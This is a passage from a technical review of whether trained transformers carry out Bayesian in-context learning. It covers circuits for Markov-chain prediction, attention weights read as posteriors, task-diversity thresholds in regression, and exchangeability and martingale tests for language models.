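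Deora and colleagues tested networks on chain orders missing from training. A network trained on orders 1 and 3 treated order-4 sequences as order 3, the closest match. On order-2 sequences, its predictions lay between the order-2 and order-3 frequencies, not clearly closer to either. An exact mixture of orders 1 and 3 would put nearly all its weight on order 3 for these sequences once the context is long enough. But the mixture's smoothed predictions also differ from the raw frequencies, so we can't tell from this result whether the network departed from the Bayesian answer.

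Errors can grow when prompts are longer than the training sequences, even if the source is unchanged. The tuned transformer for hidden states was trained on sequences of 20 observations and had an entropy error of 0.000075 bits at that length. Its average error rose to 0.0125 bits over 30 observations and 0.029 over 50. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* describes this increase as smooth and as strong evidence that the network learned a rule that works at any position. However, if the first 20 predictions are as accurate as before, the next ten must have an average error of about 0.037 bits, roughly 500 times as large. The network is still far more accurate at these lengths than the multilayer perceptron, whose error is about 0.4 bits. It has therefore learned something that carries over to longer sequences, though not how to repeat the exact update indefinitely.

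## Where in a trained transformer is the posterior computed?

Near-exact predictions don't show how a network computes them, as the LSTM's success on permutations demonstrated. To find out, researchers have to examine and alter the network's internal vectors. The clearest account of a mechanism so far is in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026), which traces a small network connection by connection.

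Their data come from $K$ Markov chains on ten states. They drew each chain's transition probabilities at random before training and then kept them fixed. Each training sequence follows one chain, chosen with equal probability, for up to 256 steps, and the network predicts the next state at each step. The chains form a finite hypothesis class in which each state depends on the one before it.

The network has two layers, each with one attention head and one feed-forward layer, and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. When the class is small enough, the network's predictions are close to the exact posterior predictive.

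### Encode, average, decode

In the trained network, the first attention layer copies the previous state to each position. The first feed-forward layer then turns every pair of neighbouring states into a vector, which serves as a code for that transition. The second attention layer spreads its weight over the whole sequence and so averages the codes. The last feed-forward layer combines this average with the current state to produce the prediction. Gibson and colleagues summarise the circuit as

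$$\hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n), \qquad \varphi_n = \frac{\lambda(s_0, s_1) + \lambda(s_1, s_2) + \cdots + \lambda(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}$$

where $\lambda$ is the encoder, $\psi$ is the decoder and $\hat{\pi}_n$ is the predicted distribution of the next state. They call the average $\varphi_n$ a task vector, because it depends mainly on which chain produced the sequence.

The encoder has to be nonlinear. Suppose two equally likely chains move between states A and B. At each step, the switching chain changes state with probability 0.9, and the repeating chain keeps its state with probability 0.9. The sequence ABABABAB contains seven switches, so the odds are about 4.8 million to one in favour of the switching chain, and the next state is A with probability 0.9. The sequence AAAABBBB contains one switch and six repeats, so the odds are 59,049 to one in favour of the repeating chain, and the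 next state is A with probability 0.1.

A linear code represents each transition as the sum of one vector for the previous state and another for the current state. In both sequences, A is the previous state in four of the seven transitions and the current state in three, so the average code is the same. Both sequences also end in B, so any decoder that uses only the average code and the last state must make the same prediction for both.

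To measure the effect of such a collision, Chedid splits a predictor's extra log loss into two parts, one from information lost in its summary and one from errors that later layers make in using what is left. Suppose two equally likely contexts share a summary, but the correct probabilities are 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. The best possible prediction for both is then 0.5, which raises the average loss by 0.368 nats, and no later layer can reduce this increase. Predicting 0.6 instead would add another 0.020 nats, which better decoding could remove.

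A feed-forward unit avoids the collision by responding to one particular pair, like the units in the hand-built network's lookup table. Gibson and colleagues conclude that the circuit needs the first feed-forward layer, but their argument shows only that some step before the average must be nonlinear. Layer normalisation is also nonlinear, because its divisor can depend on the pair, so it could in principle produce a weak version of this pair-specific code. But in the traced network, the codes that reach the average come from the feed-forward layer.

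### Cutting and swapping

Gibson and colleagues identified the circuit by disabling connections. They divided the network into 23 connections, counting the inputs to queries and keys separately. One connection at a time, they replaced the vector it carries with its average over 512 sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the connections with large effects, then disabled all the others at once to check that the ones they kept were enough.

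With 32 chains, the few remaining connections preserved much of the network's behaviour. Removing any of them made the predictions worse, and restoring any one of the others helped little. With 64 or 128 chains, the same circuit performed poorly on its own, and the network needed many more connections to recover its performance. The equation for $\varphi_n$ and $\hat{\pi}_n$ therefore describes the 32-chain network well but leaves out part of what the 64- and 128-chain networks do.

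A second experiment doesn't depend on having found every connection. Gibson and colleagues took a network trained on 128 chains and ran it on a sequence from one chain. They saved the second attention layer's output at every position, then inserted it while the network processed a sequence from a different chain. The altered network's predictions resembled those of an exact predictor that takes its posterior from the first sequence and its current state from the second. In the two-state example, inserting the average from ABABABAB into AAAABBBB would change the likely next state from B to A.

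This is the strongest evidence for the circuit because the intervention changes one quantity and the prediction changes as Bayes' rule requires. If the last layer also received evidence about the chain by another route, the second sequence would have shifted the prediction back. The same swap worked with 64 chains. It also worked, one layer earlier, in networks at a stage of training when they identified the chain only from how often each state occurred.

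### What the average contains

The swap shows that the last layer gets its information about the chain from $\varphi_n$, but it doesn't show what form that information takes. The vector might contain something close to a posterior, or it might contain the transition frequencies, from which the last layer could compute the posterior.

Gibson and colleagues first estimated how many bits of information the average carries about which chain is active. The maximum is $\log_2 K$, or 5 bits for 32 chains. They recorded the code for each of the 100 possible pairs and calculated how the average of these codes would vary over sequences with 128 transitions. This calculation uses a Gaussian approximation and treats successive transitions as independent draws. The estimate rose towards the maximum during training. With 64 chains, it fell late in training, which they attribute to the method. A high estimate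 doesn't show what form the information takes, since a full table of transition frequencies would identify the chain just as well.

They therefore trained linear decoders on the task vectors, one to identify the chain and one to recover the transition frequencies. A vector designed for one purpose also contains information about the other, so each decoder's loss needs a reference point. To provide one, they trained one set of codes to identify chains and another to report frequencies, and tried both decoders on both sets. They then scaled each decoder's loss on the transformer's vectors so that 0 equals its loss on codes made for its own task and 1 equals its loss on codes made for the other task.

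The transformer always scored above 1 for transition frequencies, meaning that its vectors contained less usable information about them than codes made to identify chains did. It scored below 1 for chain identity only when $K$ was small enough for the network's width. Gibson and colleagues conclude from this that the task vector represents the posterior over chains.

It can't contain the posterior probabilities themselves, if the equation for $\varphi_n$ is right. Let $f_{\mu\tau}$ be the share of transitions that go from state $\mu$ to state $\tau$, and $T^{(k)}_{\tau\mu}$ the probability of that move under chain $k$. Leaving out the first state, and with equal priors, the average code and the score of chain $k$ are

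$$\varphi_n = \sum_{\mu,\tau} f_{\mu\tau}\, \lambda(\mu, \tau), \qquad s_k = n \sum_{\mu,\tau} f_{\mu\tau} \log T^{(k)}_{\tau\mu}$$

The task vector can contain a compressed version of the mean log-likelihoods, because both are weighted sums of the same shares. A posterior probability is an exponential of one score divided by a sum of exponentials, which averaging codes cannot produce. The decoder for chain identity would still recover the posterior from the task vector, because the decoder applies its own softmax. On this reading, attention collects the evidence, and only the last feed-forward layer turns it into anything like a posterior.

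The decoding results are also weaker evidence that the vector represents uncertainty than that it identifies the active chain. Two chains drawn at random in this way differ by about 0.9 nats per transition, so a few dozen transitions are usually enough to identify which of 32 chains is active. Gibson and colleagues average their results over all positions, and at most of these the posterior is close to 1 for a single chain. A network that only picked the most probable chain would do well at those positions. Testing whether the vector carries graded probabilities would require the results for the first ten or twenty positions alone.

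### Compared with the hand-built network

The first steps, up to the pooled codes, are nearly the same as in the hand-built network. Gibson and colleagues also trained a stripped-down model that receives the pairs directly and averages their codes exactly. With few chains, it still predicted better than the best method that ignores the list of training chains. Once the pairs are available, this kind of inference therefore doesn't need attention weights that depend on content.

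The later steps differ between the hand-built and trained networks. The hand-built network needs at least one coordinate per hypothesis, but the trained network has only 64 dimensions for 128 chains. That is also too few to store all the transition frequencies, since a ten-state chain has 90 free ones. The trained network therefore has to compress, and the decoding results suggest that it keeps what distinguishes the training chains from one another. Its last feed-forward layer then replaces the softmax, the multiplication and the sum, and no one has found a list of $K$ probabilities at any intermediate point.

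The equation for the circuit also contains no count of transitions. In the example with two chains, ABA and ABABA have the same average code and the same current state, so the decoder must make the same prediction for both. The exact odds are 81 to one after ABA and 6,561 to one after ABABA, so the probability that the next state is B should be 0.890 and 0.900 respectively. The difference is small because the chains are so distinct, and it would be larger for similar chains. A real network might recover the count from slightly uneven attention. The start of the sequence is not an obvious marker for this, because the first state can attend only to itself and so looks much like a repeated state. In short sequences, some information about length can also be inferred from the shares, since shares of one third can't occur after two transitions. The missing count may therefore matter little in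 this task, but the equation can't be an exact account of Bayesian prediction at every length.

### Are the attention weights posterior probabilities?

In Gibson and colleagues' circuit, the evidence about which chain produced the sequence is in the values that the second head averages. The head spreads its attention weights over the sequence whichever chain produced it, so the weights contain almost no information about the chain. The popular reading that attention weights are the posterior, because they are positive and add up to one, is therefore wrong for the chains.

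Attention weights are exactly a posterior over hypotheses in the hand-built layouts where every hypothesis has its own token and its score is the query's dot product with that token. More generally, Chedid states that the weights are a posterior over positions if each scaled dot product equals a log prior plus a log-likelihood, up to a constant shared by all positions.

Chedid also gives a model in which ordinary attention meets this condition. Suppose one position is the hidden source of the query vector $q$, and $q$ equals that position's key $k_j$ plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. The log-likelihood of position $j$ is then

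$$-\frac{\lVert q - k_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\lVert k_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{\lVert q \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

plus a constant. The last term is the same for every position and cancels. If $\sigma^2 = \sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$, the first term on the right is the usual attention score. The middle term also cancels if all the keys have the same length, and with equal priors the attention weights are then exactly the posterior probabilities of the positions.

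If the keys have different lengths, attention gives more weight to the longer ones. The table shows the effect of doubling the first key's length when the keys are four-dimensional, so that $\sigma^2 = 2$, the query vector is (1.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and the second key is (0, 2, 0, 0).

| | First key (2, 0, 0, 0) | First key (4, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight on the first position | 0.731 | 0.924 |
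| Posterior of the first position, equal priors | 0.731 | 0.378 |
| Prior odds that would make them agree | 1 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

Lengthening the key moves it further from the query, which lowers the posterior but raises the attention weight. Chedid restores the match by choosing a prior proportional to $\exp(\lVert k_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, which cancels the middle term for any set of keys. The mathematics is correct, but with a prior chosen to fit the keys, every softmax head computes a posterior over positions, even in an untrained network. The identity is therefore not evidence that a particular head has learned to do Bayesian inference.

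Some tasks require a posterior over positions. If a prompt contains several items and the query is a noisy copy of one of them, the unknown is which item was copied, and each candidate has a position. In the prompts considered here, the unknown is the rule behind all the examples, which has no position unless the prompt includes a token for it.

Even correct attention weights would not be enough for a Bayesian prediction. Model averaging computes each hypothesis's prediction and then averages them, whereas a transformer averages vectors and then processes the result. Chedid illustrates the difference with two equally likely values, −1 and 1, and a later step that squares its input. Averaging first gives 0, while squaring first gives 1. The order makes no difference when the values are probability distributions over outcomes and nothing nonlinear follows. A large weight also does not imply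 a large influence. Moving weight $\delta$ from one position to another changes the head's output by $\delta$ times the difference between their values, so the output stays the same if the values are equal.

Zhang and colleagues show that a perfectly pretrained model averages over concepts, but this holds for any architecture, so it doesn't identify where a transformer does the calculation. They also show that a variant of attention, related to linear attention, encodes Bayesian model averaging and coincides with softmax attention as the prompt length goes to infinity. This result concerns what attention can represent and doesn't establish what trained heads do. The limit is also the least informative case for a finite class, because on very long prompts the posterior has usually settled on one hypothesis.

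### Geometry in the permutation network

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* makes the most detailed case that attention organises Bayesian inference in a trained network. It limits its claim to filtering (tracking a hidden state) and eliminating hypotheses, "not general Bayesian model selection". Most of the evidence about internal computation comes from the six-layer network that predicts permutations of twenty symbols. In the proposed mechanism, the first layer sets up a frame of hypotheses, the middle layers eliminate those that the examples rule out, and the last layers refine the probabilities.

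The evidence for the frame is that the first layer's keys for different symbols are nearly perpendicular. Their average absolute cosine is 0.052, compared with a reported 0.082 for random vectors in 192 dimensions. But independent Gaussian vectors should average about 0.058, so the reported baseline looks too high and most of the difference disappears. In the network for hidden states, the average is 0.061, above the 0.050 expected for random vectors in its 256 dimensions. The keys also stand for the twenty symbols, whereas the hypotheses are the $20!$ permutations, and any network that looks up symbols needs distinguishable keys.

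For the elimination stage, the paper reports that queries in deeper layers align with fewer keys, which it describes as focusing on the hypotheses that remain possible. In this task, a new input can only map to an output that hasn't occurred yet, so none of the remaining possibilities has an output position in the context to attend to. One simple solution would be to attend to the outputs already used and suppress them, which would put the largest attention weights on outcomes with posterior probability zero.

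Late in training, the outputs of attention lie along a smooth curve ordered by the entropy of the exact posterior. Between 100,000 and 150,000 steps, this curve spreads out at the low-entropy end and the predictions at late positions improve. The attention pattern hardly changes meanwhile, so the improvement apparently comes from how the network processes the information rather than from which positions it attends to. However, for a new input the entropy depends only on how many examples came before. A curve ordered by entropy is therefore also ordered by position, and a network that tracked only position would produce one too. The hidden-state task would allow a better test, because sequences of the same length have different entropies in that task.

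The paper also attributes most of the numerical update to feed-forward layers and routing to attention, which would fit the circuit that Gibson and colleagues found. As evidence, it fits a linear probe for entropy to the residual stream before each block and applies the same probe after the block. It describes the measure inconsistently, treating both negative and positive changes as improvements. Even if the sign were settled, the probe would show how easily the amount of uncertainty can be read off, not to which outcomes the network assigns high probability.

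Disabling parts of the network gives more direct but less specific evidence. Removing any one layer raises the entropy error more than tenfold, and one head in the first layer matters far more than the others. The intact network's error is only 0.003 bits, so the error can still be small after a tenfold increase. Almost any network that uses all its layers would show similar results, whatever its algorithm.

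On the hidden-state task, a network trained without attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits on sequences of 20 observations, compared with 0.000075 for the full network. On sequences of 50, the errors were 1.79 and 0.029 bits. Entropy over five possible symbols can't exceed 2.32 bits, so the restricted network's uncertainty was far from correct at that length. Updating on long sequences therefore depends on attention in the late layers, but the experiment doesn't identify what that attention does.

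## When does a trained transformer stop treating its training tasks as the finite class?

The predictor with the lowest training loss weighs the training tasks, however many there are. Trained transformers come close to this predictor when there are few tasks. When there are many, they often learn a rule that doesn't depend on the specific training tasks and works as well on new tasks as on the training tasks.

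### Regression with a growing list

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of linear regression tasks used in training. Before training, they drew $K$ weight vectors from a standard normal distribution in eight dimensions and kept them fixed. Each training sequence used one of these vectors, chosen with equal probability, for up to 16 input-output pairs with fresh inputs and noise of variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$.

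They compared the networks with two estimators. The dMMSE estimator (for "discrete minimum mean squared error") is the posterior mean for a uniform prior over the list, as in Pathak and colleagues' theorem:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{dMMSE}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k w_k, \qquad p_k \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \langle w_k, x_i\rangle)^2\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the posterior probability of task $k$.

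Ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2$ is the posterior mean when the prior is the normal distribution that the tasks came from:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here $X$ has one row for each example's input, and $y$ holds the outputs. The list of tasks appears only in the first formula.

Ridge is slightly worse than dMMSE on the listed tasks but much better on new ones, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the list contains only the weights 1 and −1, and ten examples with inputs of size 1 come from a new task with weight 0.4. If the noise cancels out, dMMSE estimates the weight as 1.000, the closer of the two listed weights, and ridge estimates it as 0.390. If the examples come from the listed weight 1 instead, dMMSE again gives 1.000 and ridge gives 0.976.

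The main network had 8 layers, a width of 128 and two attention heads, and it trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 training tasks, its error was close to that of dMMSE, so it did well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, its error on new tasks fell well below dMMSE's and approached that of ridge regression, while its error on the training tasks rose above the lowest possible value.

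At any fixed amount of training, this change is gradual. To find a threshold, Raventós and colleagues increased the number of sequences per task, which one would expect to bring a network closer to dMMSE. More training moved the predictions away from ridge for lists of 1,024 to 16,384 ($2^{14}$) tasks, but closer to ridge for lists of 32,768 ($2^{15}$) or more. The threshold for this network is therefore between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, whether they doubled the batch size or the number of steps. A smaller network, with 4 layers and a width of 64, had a threshold between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$.

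Even 32,768 training tasks cover the eight-dimensional space thinly. A new weight vector typically has a length of about 2.8, and the nearest training vector is about 0.9 away. With this many training tasks, the dMMSE estimator is still clearly worse than ridge on new tasks, so the network's success on them can't come from exact Bayesian averaging over the training tasks.

The network's performance on new tasks might come from storing the training tasks imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues tested this with an estimator that replaces each training task with a small Gaussian centered on it. They chose the Gaussian's width to minimize error on new tasks. The network still did better than this estimator, so imprecise storage doesn't explain its predictions either.

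Another possibility is that the networks with long lists hadn't trained for long enough. In the smaller network, with up to 1,024 tasks, the distance from ridge fell at first and then rose. The minimum came later for longer lists, at a step roughly proportional to $K^{0.47}$, so with four times as many tasks it took about 1.9 times as long to reach. With lists longer than that, the distance kept falling for all two million steps, far past the point where this pattern predicts a minimum. That makes slow training a less likely explanation, though no finite run can rule out a later rise.

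### Is the general rule Bayesian?

Raventós and colleagues call their result non-Bayesian because the network departs from the Bayesian predictor for its training distribution and has a higher training loss as a result. They are right if the standard is the exact posterior predictive over the training list.

However, ridge regression is also a Bayesian predictor, with a broader prior. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) point out in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* that weighing a list of training tasks and estimating a task from the context alone are both Bayesian inference, with different priors. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that the right question to ask is which assumptions a network's behaviour is Bayesian under.

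This reply would explain little if we could choose the prior afterwards to fit the network. In the regression experiment, though, the broader prior is the distribution that produced the training tasks. When Raventós and colleagues drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one, networks above the threshold learned the optimal estimator for that distribution instead. They had apparently learned the distribution's shape from a finite sample of tasks.

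Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found a case where this explanation is not enough. They drew weight vectors from a cap of the unit sphere in ten dimensions, meaning all the vectors within a chosen angle of a fixed pole. In the main experiments, every training sequence used a new vector from the cap, so there was no short list to memorise. They tested the networks on tasks from the whole sphere. Networks trained on caps of up to about 120 degrees reached their full accuracy only inside the cap, while those trained on larger caps were about equally accurate everywhere. When the outputs had noise of variance 0.25, the change came at about 135 degrees.

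The Bayesian predictor for a cap gives every task outside it a prior probability of zero. If the cap extends to 120 degrees and the true task is at 175, the nearest weight vector in the cap is 55 degrees away, which gives an excess squared error of about 0.85, but the network's error was close to zero. High-dimensional geometry can't fully explain why the change came near 120 degrees. A cap of that size contains 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions, but the change also came near 120 degrees in three dimensions, where the cap contains only 75%.

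Beyond this angle, the networks predicted about as well as ordinary least squares, which doesn't favour any region of the sphere. A prior that explains their predictions would have to include tasks from a region the training distribution excluded. Goddard and colleagues leave open what that prior would be. Calling these networks Bayesian only redescribes what they do until someone derives the prior from the architecture or the training algorithm.

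They also varied the angle and the number of tasks together, training 480 networks on 4 to 2,048 tasks each. Networks trained on few tasks generalised poorly even within the cap. Networks trained on many tasks from a small cap generalised within it but not beyond. Networks predicted accurately on the far side of the sphere only when they were trained on many tasks from a wide cap, so the number of tasks alone does not fully measure how diverse the training data are.

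### How few tasks are enough?

A general rule can take far fewer tasks to learn than the regression threshold suggests. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated the errors of a simplified network with a single attention layer, no softmax and no feed-forward layer. Apart from one minor term, its prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \Big\langle x_{\text{query}},\; \Gamma\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i \Big\rangle$$

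where $\Gamma$ is a $d \times d$ matrix that training adjusts. They measured generalisation by the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on listed ones. In the limit of high dimension, long contexts, plentiful training data and no noise, the gap is $1 - K/d$ if there are fewer tasks than dimensions, and zero if there are more.

In geometric terms, the formula reflects the fact that $K$ weight vectors span at most $K$ of the $d$ directions, so a new vector has on average a share of $1 - K/d$ of its squared length in the others. The listed tasks provide no information about how $\Gamma$ should treat those directions. With contexts of limited length, the gap shrinks in proportion to $d/K$ and is still present at $K = d$. The dMMSE estimator would need a list that grows exponentially with the dimension to do equally well on new tasks.

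In eight dimensions, this theory predicts the change at eight tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues found a threshold above 16,000. The two thresholds measure different things. The simplified network's prediction is linear in the outputs, so it can't compute the softmax weights of dMMSE for any list of tasks, and its threshold is the number of tasks it needs to learn a general rule. The network in the regression experiments can compute those weights, and its threshold is the number of tasks above which training no longer moves it towards dMMSE.

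Lu and colleagues also trained small transformers with softmax attention and feed-forward layers, and again the gap approached zero at about as many tasks as dimensions, or slightly fewer. In 20 dimensions, these networks had two blocks and a width of 21, and were trained on 4,000 sequences. Pathak and colleagues' much larger networks were also trained on 20 rules in 20 dimensions, but they predicted by weighting those rules. Since the number of tasks and the dimension were the same, the difference must come from other parts of the set-up, most likely the size of the network and the amount of data.

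### Several predictors in one network

Park and colleagues studied how a network moves from one rule to another during training. They trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences of 512 states from a fixed list of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains, each with ten states, and compared the networks with four predictors.

| | Weighs the listed chains | Ignores the list |
|---|---|---|
| Uses how often each state occurs | Posterior from state frequencies | Predicts the state frequencies themselves |
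| Uses how often each transition occurs | Exact posterior predictive for the list | Predicts from the transitions that followed the current state |

Two tests distinguish these predictors without assuming that one of them is correct. The first shuffles the sequence, which destroys information about transitions but preserves the state frequencies, so it should affect only networks that rely on transitions. The second detects use of the list of training chains by measuring whether the network's predictions on a new chain are closer to the training chains than to an equal number of newly drawn chains.

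When trained on few chains, the networks predicted by weighing the chains on the training list. With more than about 64 chains, they learned to predict directly from the observed transitions, and their error on new chains dropped abruptly to nearly the level for listed ones. A network trained on 128 chains did this after about 600 training steps, but with further training its error on new chains rose again, while its error on listed chains did not. Researchers call this transient generalisation.

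A weighted average of the four predictors reproduced the networks' outputs almost exactly. Park and colleagues chose the weights using only sequences from the listed chains, and these weights then predicted how the error on new chains would rise and fall during training. That is a harder test than the fit itself because it applies the weights to a different distribution. Still, an accurate average of outputs doesn't show that the network contains four separate circuits.

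The result also depended on the complexity of the chains. With two states, the networks appeared to weigh the list even with 2,048 chains. This is weak evidence about memorisation, because weighing the list and ignoring it lead to nearly the same predictions in this case. A two-state chain has only two free probabilities, so if the chains are spread evenly, the nearest one on the list typically differs by about 0.01, which is smaller than the error in estimating a probability from a 512-state sequence.

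### Lower loss against greater complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues proposed a formula for when a network changes from one rule to the other. They treat the network as a mixture of a memorising predictor, which weighs the list, and a generalising one, which uses the distribution that the tasks came from. The weight on the memorising predictor is $1/(1 + e^{-\eta})$, where

$$\eta = \gamma\, t^{\,1-\alpha}\, \Delta L - (C_M^{\beta} - C_G^{\beta}) \log 2$$

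Here $t$ is the number of training steps, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. $C_M$ and $C_G$ are the complexities of the two predictors, estimated as the size in bits of their compressed code and data. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

The formula has the form of Bayes' rule applied to the two predictors, with a prior that favours simple ones and evidence that accumulates during training. At first the complexity term dominates, which favours the general rule if the list is long. The memorising predictor has a lower training loss, so its advantage grows with every step and eventually outweighs its complexity. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the time of the change:

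$$t^* = \left( \frac{(C_M^{\beta} - C_G^{\beta}) \log 2}{\gamma\, \Delta L} \right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the fraction would multiply this time by four. A longer list increases the numerator, because there is more to store, and reduces $\Delta L$, because the two predictors become more alike. The time therefore grows faster than the number of tasks and can exceed the length of any practical training run.

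Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, a classification task, and a task where the network predicts the next ball from one of $K$ urns. In each condition, they fitted it to 80% of the combinations of list length and training time. For linear regression, it explained 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions on average. In the urn task, they trained networks for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512. The time of the change grew faster than the number of urns, but it deviated from the formula in these two longest runs.

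The fit is good given that it uses only three constants, but it excludes the first part of training, when neither predictor describes the network. In three classification conditions, the measured complexities favoured the wrong predictor for short lists, so Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five. The complexity of a compressed program may also be a poor guide to how hard the same calculation is for a transformer.

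They dispute the claim by Raventós and colleagues that networks above the threshold only move closer to ridge. In their own regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to both estimators, and faster towards dMMSE. So a network that moves closer to ridge isn't necessarily moving away from dMMSE. But the result doesn't settle what happens above the threshold, because 256 and 512 tasks may be too few to reach it. The smaller network in the original experiments, which also had a width of 64, reached its threshold only between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

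### Two thresholds

Gibson and colleagues found at least two separate limits. They used Park and colleagues' task and the two-layer network whose memorising circuit averages codes for transitions. The network implements the general rule with a different circuit, called a statistical induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages the states that came next.

With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorises the list without forming an induction head. Just above this number, it forms the induction head first and starts to memorise later. Memorising takes longer with more chains, but the time the induction head takes to form doesn't depend on the number of chains, and the two take equally long at this first threshold.

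Suppose the network's prediction is an average of the outputs of two circuits, with weights $\vartheta$ and $1 - \vartheta$. Training raises the weight of whichever circuit currently predicts better. It also updates each circuit in proportion to its weight, so the leading circuit learns faster and the other learns more slowly. A small lead can therefore be enough for one circuit to dominate the prediction, even if the other would have ended with a lower loss.

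Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how quickly each circuit forms during training. First they reduced the gradient for the attention to the previous state, which slows the formation of the induction head without changing what the network can compute. The threshold roughly doubled. Then they gave the last feed-forward layer the true identity of the chain, which speeds up memorisation, and the threshold rose about tenfold. The first experiment is cleaner, since supplying the identity also removes the need to infer it.

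The first experiment also challenges Wurgaft and colleagues' formula. Slowing one circuit changes neither the loss nor the compressed size of either predictor, yet it moves the boundary between them. The formula could explain this only with different fitted constants. A preference for simple predictors may partly be a preference for those that gradient descent finds quickly.

Above the second threshold, about 7,000 chains, the network would never memorise the list. Between the two thresholds, the network uses the general rule only temporarily, and the time until memorisation takes over grows in proportion to $(7000 - K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of chains. By this formula, this time is 25 times as long with 6,300 chains as with 3,500. A second method, based on the share of chains that the network memorises, puts the second threshold at about 5,000. Both numbers are extrapolations from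 the same kind of network, so the exact value is uncertain.

Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to what the network can store and decode. A rough count supports this explanation. Each chain has 90 free probabilities, so 7,000 chains have 630,000, while a two-layer transformer of width 64 with feed-forward layers of the usual size has about 100,000 weights.

To find the bottleneck, they took their stripped-down model without attention, which can't form an induction head, and measured the number of chains at which its training loss stopped being lower than the general rule's. This number grew roughly exponentially with the width of the averaged vector while the width was below 100, the number of possible pairs. Adding a layer to the encoder hardly changed this number, but removing a hidden layer from the decoder cut it by a factor of ten.

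Exponential growth is far better than the hand-built construction, whose width is proportional to $K$. It is possible in principle because a vector can distinguish many more chains than it has coordinates. Even with only two values per coordinate, ten coordinates could distinguish 1,024 chains. The decoder has to turn each vector into the right transition probabilities, which is why its depth matters so much.

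At widths of about 100 or more and with a very large number of chains, the minimal model also learned the general rule. Its averaged vector can hold a full table of transition frequencies, and the decoder can read the prediction from that table. The same encoding, averaging and decoding steps can therefore make predictions with or without weighing a list of chains, so finding this circuit in a network doesn't by itself show which class the network uses.

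### What fixes the class

In these experiments, the list of training tasks is only one of several factors that determine which class of models the transformer predicts over. Training time is another. When Gibson and colleagues' network trains on 500 chains, it first predicts as if any chain were possible and later as if only those 500 were, even though the data and architecture stay the same.

Capacity has a similar effect. When Park and colleagues made their network four times as wide, the number of chains needed for it to learn the general rule at any stage of training rose from about 64 to 1,024. In regression, making the smaller network wider or deeper raised its threshold, but making the larger one wider had no effect. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions less accurate.

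The threshold also depends on the dimension of the tasks. Raventós and colleagues found thresholds of roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 tasks in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, using a larger network and adjusting the context length and noise to the dimension. Halving the distance from a new task to its nearest neighbour on the list would take 256 times as many tasks in 8 dimensions and about 4 billion times as many in 32. The transformer therefore learns the general rule from far fewer tasks than it would take to come close to covering the space.

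Whether a transformer is Bayesian over $K$ hypotheses therefore depends on the data, the size of the network and the training time. Near a threshold, it can also depend on the random seed. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same kind of data with 94 chains, changing only the seed. Some formed an induction head early in training, and others still had none after 50,000 steps.

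## Do large language models learn in context as Bayesian predictors?

Researchers can calculate the exact Bayesian answer for a network trained on synthetic tasks because they chose the hypotheses and the prior. Nobody knows which hypotheses a large language model has learned from its training text, or with what prior probabilities. Researchers therefore test for properties that every Bayesian predictor must have, whatever its hypotheses and prior, when the examples are independent given the hypothesis.

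### Three properties

Such a predictor must make the same predictions whatever the order of the examples, because its likelihood is a product with one factor per example. Statisticians call a sequence exchangeable if every reordering has the same probability. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Can Naturally Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies a theorem of Bruno de Finetti to language models. The theorem gives the converse, that probabilities exchangeable for sequences of any length are the posterior predictive for some class and some prior. The class may be infinite, so exchangeability alone wouldn't show that a model averages over a finite class.

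The martingale property concerns forecasts further ahead. Given the data $D$, the next outcome and the outcome $k$ steps later must have the same distribution:

$$p(y_{n+1} = y \mid D) = p(y_{n+k} = y \mid D) \quad \text{for every } k \ge 1$$

Suppose a coin shows heads with probability 0.8 or 0.2, with equal prior probability. After one head, the Bayesian probability of another is 0.68. A second head would raise it to 0.765, and a tail would lower it to 0.5. The average of these two predictions, weighted by the probability of each toss, is 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68. Simulating a toss leaves the forecast unchanged on average because it adds no information. If the prediction after two heads were 0.85 instead, the average would be 0.738, and the model would predict heads with higher probability the further ahead it simulated.

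A Bayesian predictor's uncertainty about the hypothesis must also shrink at the right rate. For a coin of unknown bias, the width of the posterior falls as one over the square root of the number of tosses, so quadrupling the tosses halves the width.

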